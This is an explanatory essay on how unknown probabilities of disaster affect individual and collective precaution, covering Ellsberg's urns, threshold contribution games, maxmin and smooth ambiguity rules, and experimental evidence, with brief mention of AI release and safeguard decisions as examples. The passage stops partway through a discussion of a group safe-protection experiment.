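# Unknown probabilities of catastrophe: how they affect collective precaution, and how to present uncertain dangerous-capability estimates

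## Known risk, unknown risk and shared disasters

In collective precaution, people who share a danger make sacrifices to try to make a disaster less likely or less harmful. Researchers have studied it mostly with climate change in mind, where many countries would have to pay now to avoid a later loss to all of them. Pandemics and overfishing have a similar structure, and so do some decisions about AI models that might help someone cause severe harm. In most of these cases nobody knows the probability of disaster, and experts give wide ranges, disagree, or decline to give a number. Does a group protect itself more when nobody knows the probability than when everybody knows it?

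An unknown probability of disaster may frighten people into paying for safety, or it may give them an excuse to wait. Common sense supports both predictions, so choosing between them requires a more precise account of what it means not to know a probability and what it means for a group to protect itself.

### Ellsberg's urns

The usual starting point is a thought experiment by the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour. Urn I may hold anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls, and the player doesn't know how many. The player draws one ball and wins $100 if it is the colour they bet on, and nothing otherwise.

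Within either urn, most people do not care whether they bet on red or on black. But most would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and would also rather bet on black from Urn II than on black from Urn I. Let *p* be the probability that such a person attaches to red in Urn I. Preferring red from Urn II implies that *p* is below 1/2, and preferring black from Urn II implies that 1 − *p* is below 1/2, so *p* is above 1/2. No probability can meet both conditions, so the person is not acting on any probability for Urn I, although the leading theory of the time, by the statistician Leonard Savage, held that a rational person always acts as if he had one. A minority of people preferred Urn I for both colours, which also contradicts the theory.

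*Risk* is uncertainty in which the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as with Urn II. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty in which those probabilities are unknown or only partly known, as with Urn I. *Ambiguity aversion* means preferring a bet with known probabilities to a comparable bet with unknown ones.

For Ellsberg, ambiguity depended on the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity'" of a person's information, so it can be high even when there is plenty of evidence, if the evidence conflicts or its relevance is doubtful. Besides the urns, his examples included the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. A little evidence does not remove ambiguity. When he supposed that people had first drawn one red and one black ball from Urn I, they became somewhat less reluctant to bet on that urn, but their pattern of choices stayed the same.

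Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put hypothetical bets to colleagues, including Savage, and many kept their choices even after seeing the contradiction. Researchers have since repeated the exercise many times in laboratories with real money, and the result holds up for bets of this kind. But these bets cover only a narrow case, a chance to gain at odds of around one half.

Outside that case, ambiguity aversion is hard to find. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, measured the attitudes of more than 500 participants towards gains, losses and mixtures of the two, at several levels of likelihood. They found the familiar aversion for moderately likely gains, but for losses or less likely events, participants were mostly neutral or even preferred the ambiguous option. Participants who were not neutral avoided ambiguity for moderately likely gains and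 unlikely losses, and sought it for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses.

*Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes* recounts that Ellsberg noted in his doctoral thesis that the common finding of ambiguity aversion might owe a good deal to the focus on gains and moderate likelihoods, and might reverse for unlikely events. Several later experiments supported him for likelihoods between 10% and 30%. In one of them, however, people who learned about an unlikely ambiguous event by experiencing draws, rather than from a description, found it less attractive.

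A catastrophe is a loss, and usually an unlikely one. When losses are unlikely, some people dislike ambiguity, but most seem indifferent to it. We therefore can't conclude from the urn result alone that an unknown chance of disaster will alarm people more than a known one.

A more recent study suggests caution even about the kind of choice Ellsberg studied. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 154 people who each made 50 choices. In each round, participants divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out, at prices that changed from round to round. They knew that one account had a 1/3 chance of paying out, but knew only that the chances of the other two added up to 2/3. (The design mirrors another of Ellsberg's examples, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.) A comparison group of 168 people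 did the same task knowing that each account had a 1/3 chance.

The study used what economists call a revealed-preference test, which measures how closely a person's choices fit some stable ranking of the options, without assuming a formula for that ranking in advance. By this measure, people were as consistent under unknown probabilities as under known ones. They also came equally close in both cases to maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. Still, for 42.9% of participants, the model that best fit their choices was one that can put extra weight on the worse-paying of the two unknown accounts. For 44.8%, the best-fitting model gave all three accounts equal chances. The average extra weight was slight, which Dembo and colleagues read as mild ambiguity aversion. So even with gains and middling odds, where aversion is easiest to find, nearly half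 the sample behaved much as if the unknown chances were known. Any statement about how people respond to ambiguity is therefore an average over individuals who differ a lot.

### A shared danger in the laboratory

Each of these participants faced the danger alone. The game researchers most often use to study a shared danger comes from Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account without talking to the others, then sees what everyone gave. The group's target is €120, or €20 per player, which averages €2 a round. If the group reaches the target, players keep the money they have not contributed. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability they knew from the start. Players never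 get their contributions back. The contributions of successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

The €120 is a *threshold*, the total contribution needed to avert disaster. In games about using up a resource, the threshold is the total use that triggers disaster.

Milinski and colleagues ran the game with three different chances of loss, using ten groups for each. The middle columns of the table follow from the rules, assuming players care only about their expected money.

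| Chance of losing the rest if the group misses €120 | Expected earnings per player if nobody gives | Earnings per player if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups reach the target less often when the chance of loss is lower, but missing it is a financial mistake only in the 90% row. At 10%, players do better on average by keeping their money and taking the gamble. At 50%, free riding by everyone and cooperation by everyone have the same expected payoff, which is why Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023) chose 50% for their own version of the game in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*. At 90%, paying is worth five times as much on average as not paying, yet half the groups still missed the target, most of them narrowly.

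Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) point out in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* that the game with a 90% chance of loss has two symmetric equilibria, in which all players give the same amount and none gains by changing their contribution alone. In the first, everyone gives €20. If the other five have put in €100, the sixth player keeps €20 by paying his share and can expect only €4 by paying nothing. In the second, nobody gives anything. If the other five keep their money, the sixth does better to keep his too, because even his whole €40 would not reach the €120 target. A sensible player's choice therefore depends on what he expects from the other five. He may also give slightly less than his share, hoping somebody else will fill the gap, and if several players do this the group ends up a few euros short.

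These counts come from few groups. If the true success rates at 90% and 50% were equal, a split at least as uneven as five against one would still turn up about one time in seven (by Fisher's exact test). The evidence for a difference between 90% and 10% is stronger. Success rates also vary a good deal between settings. Vicens and colleagues repeated the 90% version with visitors at a fair in Barcelona, and all 24 groups with equal starting money reached the target. Their players gave more than the fair share in the early rounds and stopped once the target was safe, whereas in 2008 contributions had lagged and the successful groups had to catch up at the end. The visitors were also a more varied crowd, and successful groups were paying for trees in a local forest instead of an advertisement. It is hard to say which of these differences mattered, so the effect of ambiguity has to be measured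 within one experiment, not by comparing success rates from different ones.

The 2008 experiment could not compare known and unknown risk, because every player knew the chance of loss. It measured only how groups respond to different levels of known risk.

### Three things that may be unknown

The organisers of this game could create uncertainty in several ways. They could hide the *probability of loss*, so that the players know the target is €120 but not whether the chance of losing everything after a miss is 10% or 90%. They could hide the *location of the threshold*, which might be anywhere between, say, €80 and €160. Or they could hide the *size of the loss*, so that a miss might cost the players a tenth of their remaining money or all of it. Each kind of uncertainty is risk if the players know the odds of the different values, and ambiguity if they do not.

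These three affect a contributor's incentives differently, though public argument tends to treat them all as "uncertainty about the disaster". Suppose the common account stands at €118 in the last round, the target is known to be €120, and a player has €20 left. If nobody else will contribute, €2 from him saves the group and he keeps €18 for certain. That is more than he could expect to keep by letting the group fail, provided the chance of loss is above 10%. He therefore has reason to contribute even without knowing the exact probability, as long as he is confident that it exceeds 10%.

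Suppose instead that the chance of loss is known to be 90% but the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between €80 and €160. All six players have given €20, so the account holds €120 and the group has an even chance of having met the target. One more euro from one player raises that chance by only 1/80. On average, the giver ends up about 34 cents worse off, while each of the other five gains about 22 cents. The group would gain from the extra euro, but no player has a selfish reason to give it.

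Ignorance about the size of the loss resembles ignorance about its probability more closely. A player who cares only about expected money treats a 50% chance of losing everything the same as a certain loss of half, and it makes no difference to that player whether the probability or the size of the loss is vague. Real people may well treat the two kinds of ignorance differently.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports experiments in which cooperation survived uncertainty about the impact of crossing a dangerous threshold but collapsed under uncertainty about where the threshold lay. The experiments did not test an unknown probability of loss, which needs separate experiments and some theory. The theory is needed because a dislike of ambiguity can make a person do more or less to prevent a loss, depending on their decision rule and on how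 their effort changes the odds.

### Two kinds of group

Groups differ in how they make decisions. The players in the collective-risk game are *independent contributors*, who share a danger but each decide alone how much to give towards averting it. A committee that settles on one course of action by discussion, vote or delegation makes a *joint decision*. Countries that set their own emission targets are independent contributors. So are several AI companies that each decide how much to spend on safeguards against a harm that would reach far beyond their own customers. A panel inside one company that decides whether to release a model makes a joint decision.

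Suppose each group of six players in the 2008 experiment had held its €240 in common and decided together, once, whether to pay €120. Paying would have left the group with €120 for certain, while refusing would have left it with an expected €24, given the 90% chance of loss. Few committees would be likely to refuse. Yet when players contributed independently at the same stakes, half the groups missed the target. The risk was the same in both cases, so the failures probably had more to do with what the players expected of one another than with their willingness to gamble.

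An unknown probability can therefore affect independent contributors in two ways. It may change how bad the danger looks to each of them and what each expects the others to do. A player who is neutral towards ambiguity may still hold back because he thinks the others will treat the missing number as a reason to give less. A small loss of confidence in the others can be enough to make giving pointless, because if one of the six gives nothing, the other five must give €24 each, and if three give nothing, the remaining three must give everything they have.

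On a committee, a single choice binds everyone, so members have little reason to worry about whether others will contribute. Their choice may instead be influenced by who speaks first, how the votes are counted and whether members have to give reasons. Some researchers have asked groups to agree on one bet about Ellsberg's urns, which tests how ambiguity affects joint decisions. Even if ambiguity had no effect on such groups, it might still stop independent contributors from cooperating, because each has to worry about what the others will do. And if cooperation among independent contributors did collapse, that wouldn't show that a review panel given the same vague probability would be too lax.

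## Why an unknown probability can raise or lower prevention

Economic theory gives no general answer to whether a person takes more care when the chance of loss is unknown. This is true even for someone who faces the loss alone, so that free riding plays no part, and who has one opportunity to act before the danger strikes or passes. The answer depends on what the person doesn't know and on how the protective effort works.

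Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two kinds of effort in 1972. *Prevention* is costly effort that lowers the probability of a loss, such as clearing dry brush from around a house. *Self-insurance* is costly effort that lowers the size of a loss but not its probability, such as keeping valuables in a fireproof safe. (Most of the literature calls prevention "self-protection".)

### Two rules for choosing without known odds

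Both of the leading rules start from a list of scenarios. Let θ stand for one scenario, which fixes the chance of loss with the effort and without it. Write *p*(*a*, θ) for the chance of loss in scenario θ if the person takes action *a*. Within a scenario the odds are known, so the expected utility of the action is

*U*(*a*, θ) = *p*(*a*, θ) × *u*(wealth after a loss) + [1 − *p*(*a*, θ)] × *u*(wealth without a loss)

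where *u* measures how much the person values each level of wealth, after paying for any effort.

The *maxmin rule*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, judges each option by its expected value under the least favourable probability considered possible:

*V*(*a*) = the minimum of *U*(*a*, θ) over all scenarios θ

The person takes the action with the highest *V*. The rule doesn't weight scenarios, so any scenario the person considers possible counts in full. This accounts for the choices people usually make between Ellsberg's urns. The worst case is an urn with few red balls for a bet on red and an urn with few black balls for a bet on black, so both bets look worse than a bet at even odds.

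Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a less extreme rule:

*V*(*a*) = the sum over all scenarios of *q*(θ) × φ(*U*(*a*, θ))

Here *q*(θ) is the weight the person gives to scenario θ, and the weights add up to one. The function φ (phi) always rises with *U*, and its shape expresses the person's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the person is ambiguity neutral, which means they average the scenarios and act as if the average probability were the known one. If φ flattens out as *U* rises, the person is ambiguity averse, and a bad scenario lowers *V* by more than an equally good one raises it. The curve of *u* separately expresses how much the person dislikes ordinary risk. Klibanoff and colleagues describe the maxmin rule as a limiting case of their own, approached as ambiguity aversion grows without bound.

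### A loss of 100

Suppose the possible loss is 100 and the chooser cares only about expected money, so *u* is a straight line. If effort is known to cut the chance of loss from 10% to 5%, the expected loss falls from 10 to 5, so the effort is worth 5 under either rule.

Now suppose the chance is either 2% or 18%, and effort halves it in both scenarios. A maxmin chooser looks at the worse scenario, where effort cuts the expected loss from 18 to 9. The effort is worth 9 to this chooser, who will therefore pay 6 for it, but would have refused to at the known odds.

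Next suppose the chance of catastrophe is known to be 10%, but nobody knows whether effort would remove the danger or do nothing. The expected loss is 10 without effort, and in the worst case it is still 10 with effort. The maxmin chooser therefore values the effort at 0 and refuses to pay 4 for it, although it would be worth 10 if it were known to work.

The table adds two choosers who give the two scenarios equal weight. One is ambiguity-neutral, and the other is moderately ambiguity-averse and follows the smooth rule with φ(*U*) = −*e*^(−0.1*U*).

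| Chance of loss without effort | Chance of loss with effort | Value to a neutral chooser | Value to a moderately averse chooser | Value to a maxmin chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2% or 18% | 1% or 9% | 5 | 7.1 | 9 |
| 5% or 15% | 0% or 10% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 0% or 10% | 5 | 3.8 | 0 |

Like the maxmin chooser, the moderately averse chooser buys at 6 when the danger is ambiguous and refuses at 4 when the remedy is ambiguous. So the pattern does not depend on using the maxmin rule, which counts only the worst case.

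In these examples, the effect of ambiguity aversion depends on whether the baseline danger or the remedy is ambiguous. Halving an unknown danger does the most good in the bad scenario, to which an ambiguity-averse person gives extra weight, and it brings the two expected losses closer together (from 2 and 18 to 1 and 9). An unproven remedy has the opposite effect, because the chooser starts with a definite expected loss of 10 and, after paying for the remedy, faces an expected loss of either 0 or 10. In the third row, effort lowers the chance by five percentage points in both scenarios, so the gap between them stays the same and aversion to ambiguity changes nothing.

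Often both the danger and the remedy's effectiveness are ambiguous, and a frightening danger then does not guarantee more prevention. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 18%, and the remedy either removes the danger or does nothing. The maxmin value of effort is 0, because the worst case is an 18% chance with or without it. The moderately averse chooser, with equal weights on all four combinations, values the effort at 4.5, compared with 5 for the neutral chooser.

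In the collective-risk game, hiding the probability of loss makes the danger ambiguous, whereas a player who doesn't know the target can't tell whether contributing one more euro will change anything.

### When the loss leaves people short of money

The example treats a euro as equally valuable before and after the loss. For most people, a euro is worth more after the loss, when they have less money, and this changes some of the results.

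Using the smooth rule, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) showed in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* that an ambiguity-averse person behaves like an ambiguity-neutral person with more pessimistic beliefs. The pessimistic probability is an average of the possible ones, with each scenario weighted by *q*(θ) times the slope of φ at that scenario's expected utility. Because φ is steeper where expected utility is low, the bad scenarios gain weight.

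Pessimism always favours self-insurance against a simple loss. A fireproof safe helps only if there is a fire, so it is worth more to someone who thinks a fire more likely. Alary and colleagues found that ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance and the share of a loss that people insure, and lowers the deductible they choose. With several possible outcomes, the self-insurance result requires that all the ambiguity concern the chance of one outcome, and that this outcome be worse than the certain amount the person would accept in place of all the others. The result also assumes that everyone knows how well the safe works. If the safe might protect everything or nothing and the odds are unknown, a maxmin chooser would pay nothing for it.

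Pessimism about the chance of a loss can lead a person to spend less on preventing it. Suppose effort lowers that chance by one percentage point in every scenario. The benefit depends on the difference in utility between having the loss and avoiding it, not on how likely the loss is. But the person pays for the effort whether or not the loss occurs, and can least spare the money if it does. A pessimist thinks the loss is more likely, so they expect the payment to reduce their utility more, and they spend less.

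This effect is small in a simple example. Someone with wealth of 200, a possible loss of 100 and logarithmic utility would pay about 1.26 for each percentage point cut from a known 10% chance of loss. If the chance is unknown and the person acts as if it were 18%, they would pay about 1.17. Ambiguity aversion reduces prevention here by only about 7%, much less than the changes in the table above.

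Alary and colleagues proved that the reduction holds for people who dislike a given gamble less as they grow richer, provided the loss is bad enough. The reduction is larger if the effort also widens the spread of possible probabilities, as an unproven remedy does. In the abstract of their 2012 manuscript, they wrote that ambiguity aversion "decreases" the demand for self-protection, but they changed this to "may decrease" in the version published in *The Economic Journal* a year later.

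The more careful wording is compatible with the result of Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*. Snow found that ambiguity aversion raises prevention if effort cuts the chance of loss by the same proportion in every scenario, as in the 2%-or-18% example. The two theorems are consistent because they describe different kinds of remedy. A smoke detector that prevents a third of serious fires in any house fits Snow's assumption, but an untested flood barrier does not.

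Treich (2010), in *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, showed that ambiguity aversion can make spending on prevention less of a sacrifice when people risk death, the reverse of its effect when they risk a financial loss. The value of a statistical life is what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, scaled up to one whole death. If each of 100,000 people would pay €50 to remove a risk of one in 100,000, that value is €5 million. Treich found that ambiguity aversion raises this value whenever an extra euro is worth more to a living person than to a dead one. Someone who takes a gloomier view of an unknown death risk sees less point in saving money that they may not live to spend. But ambiguity aversion may also reduce the benefit of prevention, so Treich left its overall effect on prevention open. His numerical example also suggested that ambiguity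 aversion could not justify the large extra margin that environmental policy appears to allow for unknown risks.

The timing of the effort also matters. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, gives the example of a young person deciding whether to exercise to avoid a heart attack in old age. The effort comes decades before the danger, when the person's circumstances are settled, so ambiguity about the heart attack affects only the benefit of the effort, not its burden. In this setting, Berger found that ambiguity aversion raises prevention, or at least doesn't reduce it, as long as effort does not add to the ambiguity and the person shows *ambiguity prudence*. Ambiguity prudence here means that the person's aversion to ambiguity stays the same or weakens as their prospects improve.

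| What the effort does | Effect of ambiguity aversion if people pay when the danger strikes | Effect if they pay beforehand and show ambiguity prudence |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of loss by the same proportion in every scenario | More prevention (Snow) | More prevention (Berger) |
| Cuts it by the same amount in every scenario | Less prevention (Alary and colleagues) | The same or more prevention (Berger) |
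| Widens the range of possible chances | Less prevention (Alary and colleagues) | No general answer (Berger) |
| Shrinks the loss itself by a known amount | More self-insurance (Alary and colleagues) | More self-insurance (Berger) |

Berger thinks it less plausible that effort adds to the ambiguity. He is probably right about exercise and heart disease, since a great deal of evidence links the two. But for a new and untried protection against a rare disaster, the unfavourable row of the table may well apply.

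These theorems compare an ambiguity-averse person with an ambiguity-neutral one who faces the same unknown probability. They also apply to the comparison between an unknown probability and a known one, because a neutral person acts on the average of the possible probabilities, just as an averse person would if that average were known for certain. They do not cover an increase in existing ambiguity. *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity* does, and finds that ambiguity aversion alone is not enough to make people pay more for safety as they perceive more ambiguity. The effect also depends on higher-order attitudes, above all ambiguity prudence. So someone who spends more on safety because the odds are unknown may not spend even more when the experts' range widens.

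### Several unknowns at once

Climate policy involves ambiguity about both the danger and the remedy. In 2025 Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang published a model in which one decision maker, following the smooth rule, chooses how far to cut carbon emissions. The publisher, KeAi, gives their illustrative figures in its summary, *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025). Without ambiguity, the best policy cuts emissions by 51.49% from business as usual, at a cost of 0.80% of output.

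Aversion to ambiguity about how strongly the climate responds to emissions raises the best emissions cut to 56.93%, and aversion to ambiguity about the economic damage from warming raises it to 54.11%. Aversion to ambiguity about the cost-effectiveness of cuts lowers it to 48.79%. Two sources of ambiguity that change the cut in the same direction have a stronger effect together, while ambiguity about damage and ambiguity about abatement cost offset each other.

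The directions match the simple example: the decision maker does more when in doubt about the climate and less when in doubt about the remedy. None of the shifts exceeds six percentage points, from a base of about fifty percent. Beliefs can have a far larger effect than attitudes to ambiguity. In the same model, a decision maker who thinks that others overstate climate change or its damage may cut emissions much less, or not at all. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and chosen parameters, and are not a forecast of what governments will do.

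### How individuals behave

Few experiments test these theorems directly, but several are relevant to parts of them. The evidence on insurance is consistent with the theory. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2011) reports an experiment with large sums of money and very small chances of loss. Many participants would pay nothing for insurance whether the chance was exact or ambiguous, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the chance was ambiguous, fewer participants would pay nothing, and the rest would pay more.

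In that experiment, multiplying the ambiguous chance of loss by 1,000 also hardly changed people's willingness to pay, though under either rule it should have changed a lot. How worried people felt explained their willingness to pay much better than the probability they had in mind. They may have bought more cover under ambiguity because not knowing the probability worried them, rather than because they weighed up scenarios.

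*Ambiguity Vulnerability* (Akbari, Alladi and colleagues, 2023) tests how an ambiguous danger in the background affects a decision about something else. In the experiment, 471 people chose how much of $100 to put into an investment with an even chance of tripling or losing all its value. Each person also had a separate background income that they could not influence. Depending on the version, this income was a certain $100, $200 or nothing at even odds, or $200 or nothing at unknown odds. Participants picked their own winning colour so that they would not suspect the researchers of rigging the draw.

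Average investment was $54.30 with the certain income, $45.60 with the risky one and $40.50 with the ambiguous one. People invested about 11% less when the background odds were unknown than when they were known to be even, a pattern the researchers call *ambiguity vulnerability*. The pattern appeared in 44% of participants, while 38% invested the same amount in both cases and nearly 18% invested more under ambiguity. The difference was not reliable among the minority whose other choices suggested that greater wealth did not make them more willing to gamble. The incentives were also weak, since the researchers paid only five of the 471 participants.

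The task had no preventive option, so this result does not show that an unknown danger leads people to invest more in prevention. Participants could only take less of a gamble that was favourable on average. Paying for an uncertain remedy is a similar gamble, so someone made nervous by an unknown danger might spend less on an unproven safeguard, although Akbari and colleagues did not test that.

Berger's results also depend on ambiguity prudence, and the evidence that people have it is mixed. Cornand, Erazo Diaz and colleagues (2023), in *On the robustness of higher order attitudes to ambiguity framing*, tested it with 209 students in Lyon. In a typical task, a student had a 50% chance of winning €30 and faced two possible unwelcome changes to that chance. One would lower it to 25%. The other would make it uncertain, anywhere within 25 percentage points of its current level. An ambiguity-prudent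 person would rather face exactly one of these changes, with each equally likely, than have an equal chance of facing both or neither.

Students made five such choices in each format, so choosing at random would give an average of 2.5 prudent choices. The average was 2.50 when the problem described the chance of the good outcome. It fell to 2.31 when the problem described the chance of the bad outcome, which is weak evidence of a slight preference for combining the bad news. When the researchers described the certain change as good news instead of bad, students were prudent on average in the bad-outcome format, making 2.87 prudent choices. An earlier experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues had found ambiguity prudence using the good-outcome format and numbers alone. Cornand and colleagues used moving diagrams, and suspect this may explain part of the difference.

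In theory, these changes of wording should not matter, since a 60% chance of winning is the same as a 40% chance of losing. But the wording also affected plain ambiguity aversion, which was stronger when the problem described the bad outcome. Most of that difference came from students who did poorly on a short test of careful reasoning. This is a problem for prevention because people who assess a danger usually state the chance of the bad outcome, and Cornand and colleagues found no prudence in that format when the problem involved two pieces of bad news. Their test for prudence is also weaker than Berger's condition, so anyone who consistently fails the test also fails his condition.

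### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

An obvious objection to both rules is that a sensible person would not follow them. The maxmin chooser in the example buys the first effort at 6 and refuses the second at 4. If the scenarios are equally likely, each effort saves 5 on average, so the chooser ends up 2 worse off on average than someone who refused the first and bought the second. Savage's theory, which uses a single probability, would rule this out.

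Defenders reply that the assumption of equal odds has no basis. If the evidence doesn't show whether the danger is 2% or 18%, it doesn't support an average of 10% either. The true chance may be 18%, in which case spending 6 saves 9. People routinely pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, and few call them irrational, because the insurance limits their losses. On this view, paying extra to limit the damage from a wrong guess about the odds is reasonable for the same reason.

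This defence suits the maxmin rule better than the smooth one. Someone using the smooth rule puts weights on the scenarios, so they could multiply each scenario's probability by its weight and add the results to get a single probability. An ambiguity-averse person declines to do this and, as Berger notes, breaks a standard axiom about how to treat a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries. The maxmin rule avoids this objection because it has no weights, but its answer depends on which scenarios are included. Adding a 30% scenario to the 2% and 18% ones, however far-fetched it is, raises the value of halving the danger from 9 to 15.

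Theorists also disagree about the smooth model. Larry Epstein argued in 2010, using thought experiments like Ellsberg's, that it has difficulties, and *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that the model handles his cases naturally. Part of the dispute is whether the model separates how much ambiguity a person faces from how much they dislike it. If it doesn't, we can infer little about how a person would treat an unknown chance of disaster from their ambiguity aversion in urn experiments.

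The maxmin rule is hardest to defend when people doubt the remedy. Under it, they refuse to pay 4 for something that may remove the whole danger and at worst wastes the 4, which is an odd way to be cautious. Under another cautious rule, minimax regret, people choose the option with the smallest possible regret in the worst case, where regret is how much worse off they are than if they had made the better choice. Paying 4 for the unproven remedy risks a regret of 4 if it fails, while refusing risks a regret of 6 if it would have worked, so people following this rule would buy it. For the 2%-or-18% danger, paying 6 risks a regret of 5 and refusing risks only 3, so they would refuse. Both rules guard against not knowing the odds, but they lead to opposite choices on both purchases.

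## Contributions when the chance of disaster is unknown

Unlike someone who faces a danger alone, each independent contributor has to guess what the others will do to work out what their own effort would achieve.

### When paying one's share makes sense

Suppose each player has wealth *w*, and the group reaches its target only if every player gives a share *c*. If the group misses, each player loses whatever he has left with probability *p*. A player who expects all the others to give keeps *w* − *c* for certain by giving too. If he gives nothing, the group misses and he can expect to keep (1 − *p*) × *w*. If he cares only about expected money, he gives when

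*w* − *c* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *w*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ *c*/*w*

For a player to contribute, the chance of loss must be at least as large as the fraction of his wealth that the group needs from him. In the game that Milinski and colleagues devised, the fair share is €20 out of €40, so the cut-off is 50%. At a known 40%, the player keeps €20 if he contributes and can expect €24 if he refuses, so he refuses.

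Now suppose he knows only that the chance of loss lies between 20% and 80%. Under the maxmin rule he judges a refusal by its worst case, an 80% chance of loss, which would leave him with an expected €8. He gives, because giving leaves him with €20. Part of this change comes from the higher average, since the middle of that range is 50%, not 40%. But he would also give if the range were 20% to 60%, which does average 40%, because a refusal would then be worth €16 in the worst case. An ambiguity-neutral player who weights that range evenly would refuse, as he would at a known 40%. An optimist who judged a refusal by its best case, a 20% chance of loss, would refuse under either range.

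Ambiguity about the probability can change the decision only when the range includes the cut-off. If the whole range lies on one side of it, all these players make the same choice. The cut-off depends on how much the player dislikes risk. Someone whose utility is the square root of his money would give €20 of his €40 at any chance of loss above about 29%, so he would give it even if he knew the chance was exactly 40%.

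All of this assumes that the others give. If they give nothing, one player's €20 still leaves the group €100 short, so he has no reason to give, however pessimistic he is about the danger. At an 80% chance of loss, he can expect €8 if he keeps his money and €4 if he gives half of it away. An unknown probability can therefore make universal giving an equilibrium where it was not one before, but universal refusal remains an equilibrium too. When nobody else gives and the worst case is certain loss, a maxmin player is indifferent between giving and keeping his money, since he expects to end up with nothing either way.

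### Doubt about the other players

Most contributors are somewhere between these two extremes of confidence. Let *q* be the probability a player attaches to all the others giving their shares, and suppose that otherwise none of them gives. When the share is half a player's wealth, giving leaves the player at least as well off on average if *q* is at least (1 − *p*)/*p*. The player therefore needs to be about 67% sure of the others when the chance of loss is 60%, 25% sure when it is 80%, and about 11% sure when it is 90%.

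So when the disaster seems more likely, a player needs less confidence in the others to contribute. A maxmin player who faces a 20% to 80% chance of loss acts as if it were 80%, and needs only 25% confidence. But he may not know *q* either. If he applies the same rule to it, he uses the lowest value he considers possible, which makes him less willing to contribute. If he can't rule out that everyone else will refuse, he refuses too.

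Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey (2002) studied this second kind of ambiguity, about what the other players will do. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022) summarises their finding that its effect depends on how one person's effort interacts with everyone else's. Efforts are *strategic substitutes* if each person has less reason to contribute when the others contribute more. Sandbags against a flood may work this way, if the first hundred bags protect a street better than the second hundred. A resident who fears that the neighbours will do little then fills more bags himself. Since people tend to give too little to a common cause, more ambiguity leaves everyone better off when efforts are substitutes.

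Efforts are *strategic complements* if each person has more reason to contribute when the others do, as when a dyke holds only if every household builds its own stretch. A resident who fears that the neighbours will do little doesn't build his own, and more ambiguity leaves everyone worse off.

In a threshold game, pessimism about the other players raises a player's contribution until the gap he expects to fill is too large, and then he gives nothing. At a 90% chance of loss, a player who gives nothing can expect to keep only €4 of his €40 if the group fails. If the other five have given €90 instead of €100, he should add €30 instead of €20, because the €10 he has left is still better than €4. He should fill any gap up to €36 and give nothing if it is larger.

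Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite experiments that support both halves of the theory. In games where a player does best by giving a moderate amount rather than everything or nothing, earlier researchers found that people gave more when they were less sure about the other players. Kelsey and Sara le Roux reported in 2018 that ambiguity about other players had opposite effects in games of substitutes and complements, and that it mattered more in games than in decisions people made alone. Those experiments varied only how much people knew about each other, not the danger itself.

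### The thief and the safe

To test the effect of ambiguity about the danger, Brañas-Garza and colleagues recruited 1,500 people who matched the Spanish population by region, age, sex and education. In the experiment, run in June 2021, each person belonged to a group of five and had €5 in a shared safe. A thief might steal everything, but the members could pay to make the safe more secure. They decided once, privately and at the same time.

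The group needed either €5 or €10 in total. If it paid enough, the safe held nine times out of ten, and if it paid too little, the thief succeeded nine times out of ten. Some versions replaced each of these odds with a range, "at least" eight times out of ten. Some participants knew that the €5 and €10 targets were equally likely, and others knew only that the target would be one or the other. Combining the two variations gave four versions, and each participant saw one.

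The table gives a group's chance of keeping its money, as a maxmin player would judge it. The last column lists the total contributions possible in equilibrium if everyone gives the same amount and cares only about expected money. It leaves out equilibria in which a player could switch to a gift that is never worse and sometimes better.

| What is ambiguous | Group pays less than €5 | Group pays €5 to €9.99 | Group pays €10 or more | Possible equilibrium totals |
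|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 50% | 90% | €0, €5 or €10 |
| The target | 10% | 10% | 90% | €0 or €10 |
| The chance of loss | 0% | 40% | 80% | €5 or €10 |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 80% | €10 |

When all the odds are known and the other members of a group each give €2, a member can expect €2.70 if he does the same (a 90% chance of keeping €3) and €2.50 if he gives nothing (a 50% chance of keeping €5). This 20-cent advantage from giving grows to only 40 cents when the chance of loss is ambiguous, but to €2.20 when the target is ambiguous, because a maxmin player assumes that any total below €10 will miss the target.

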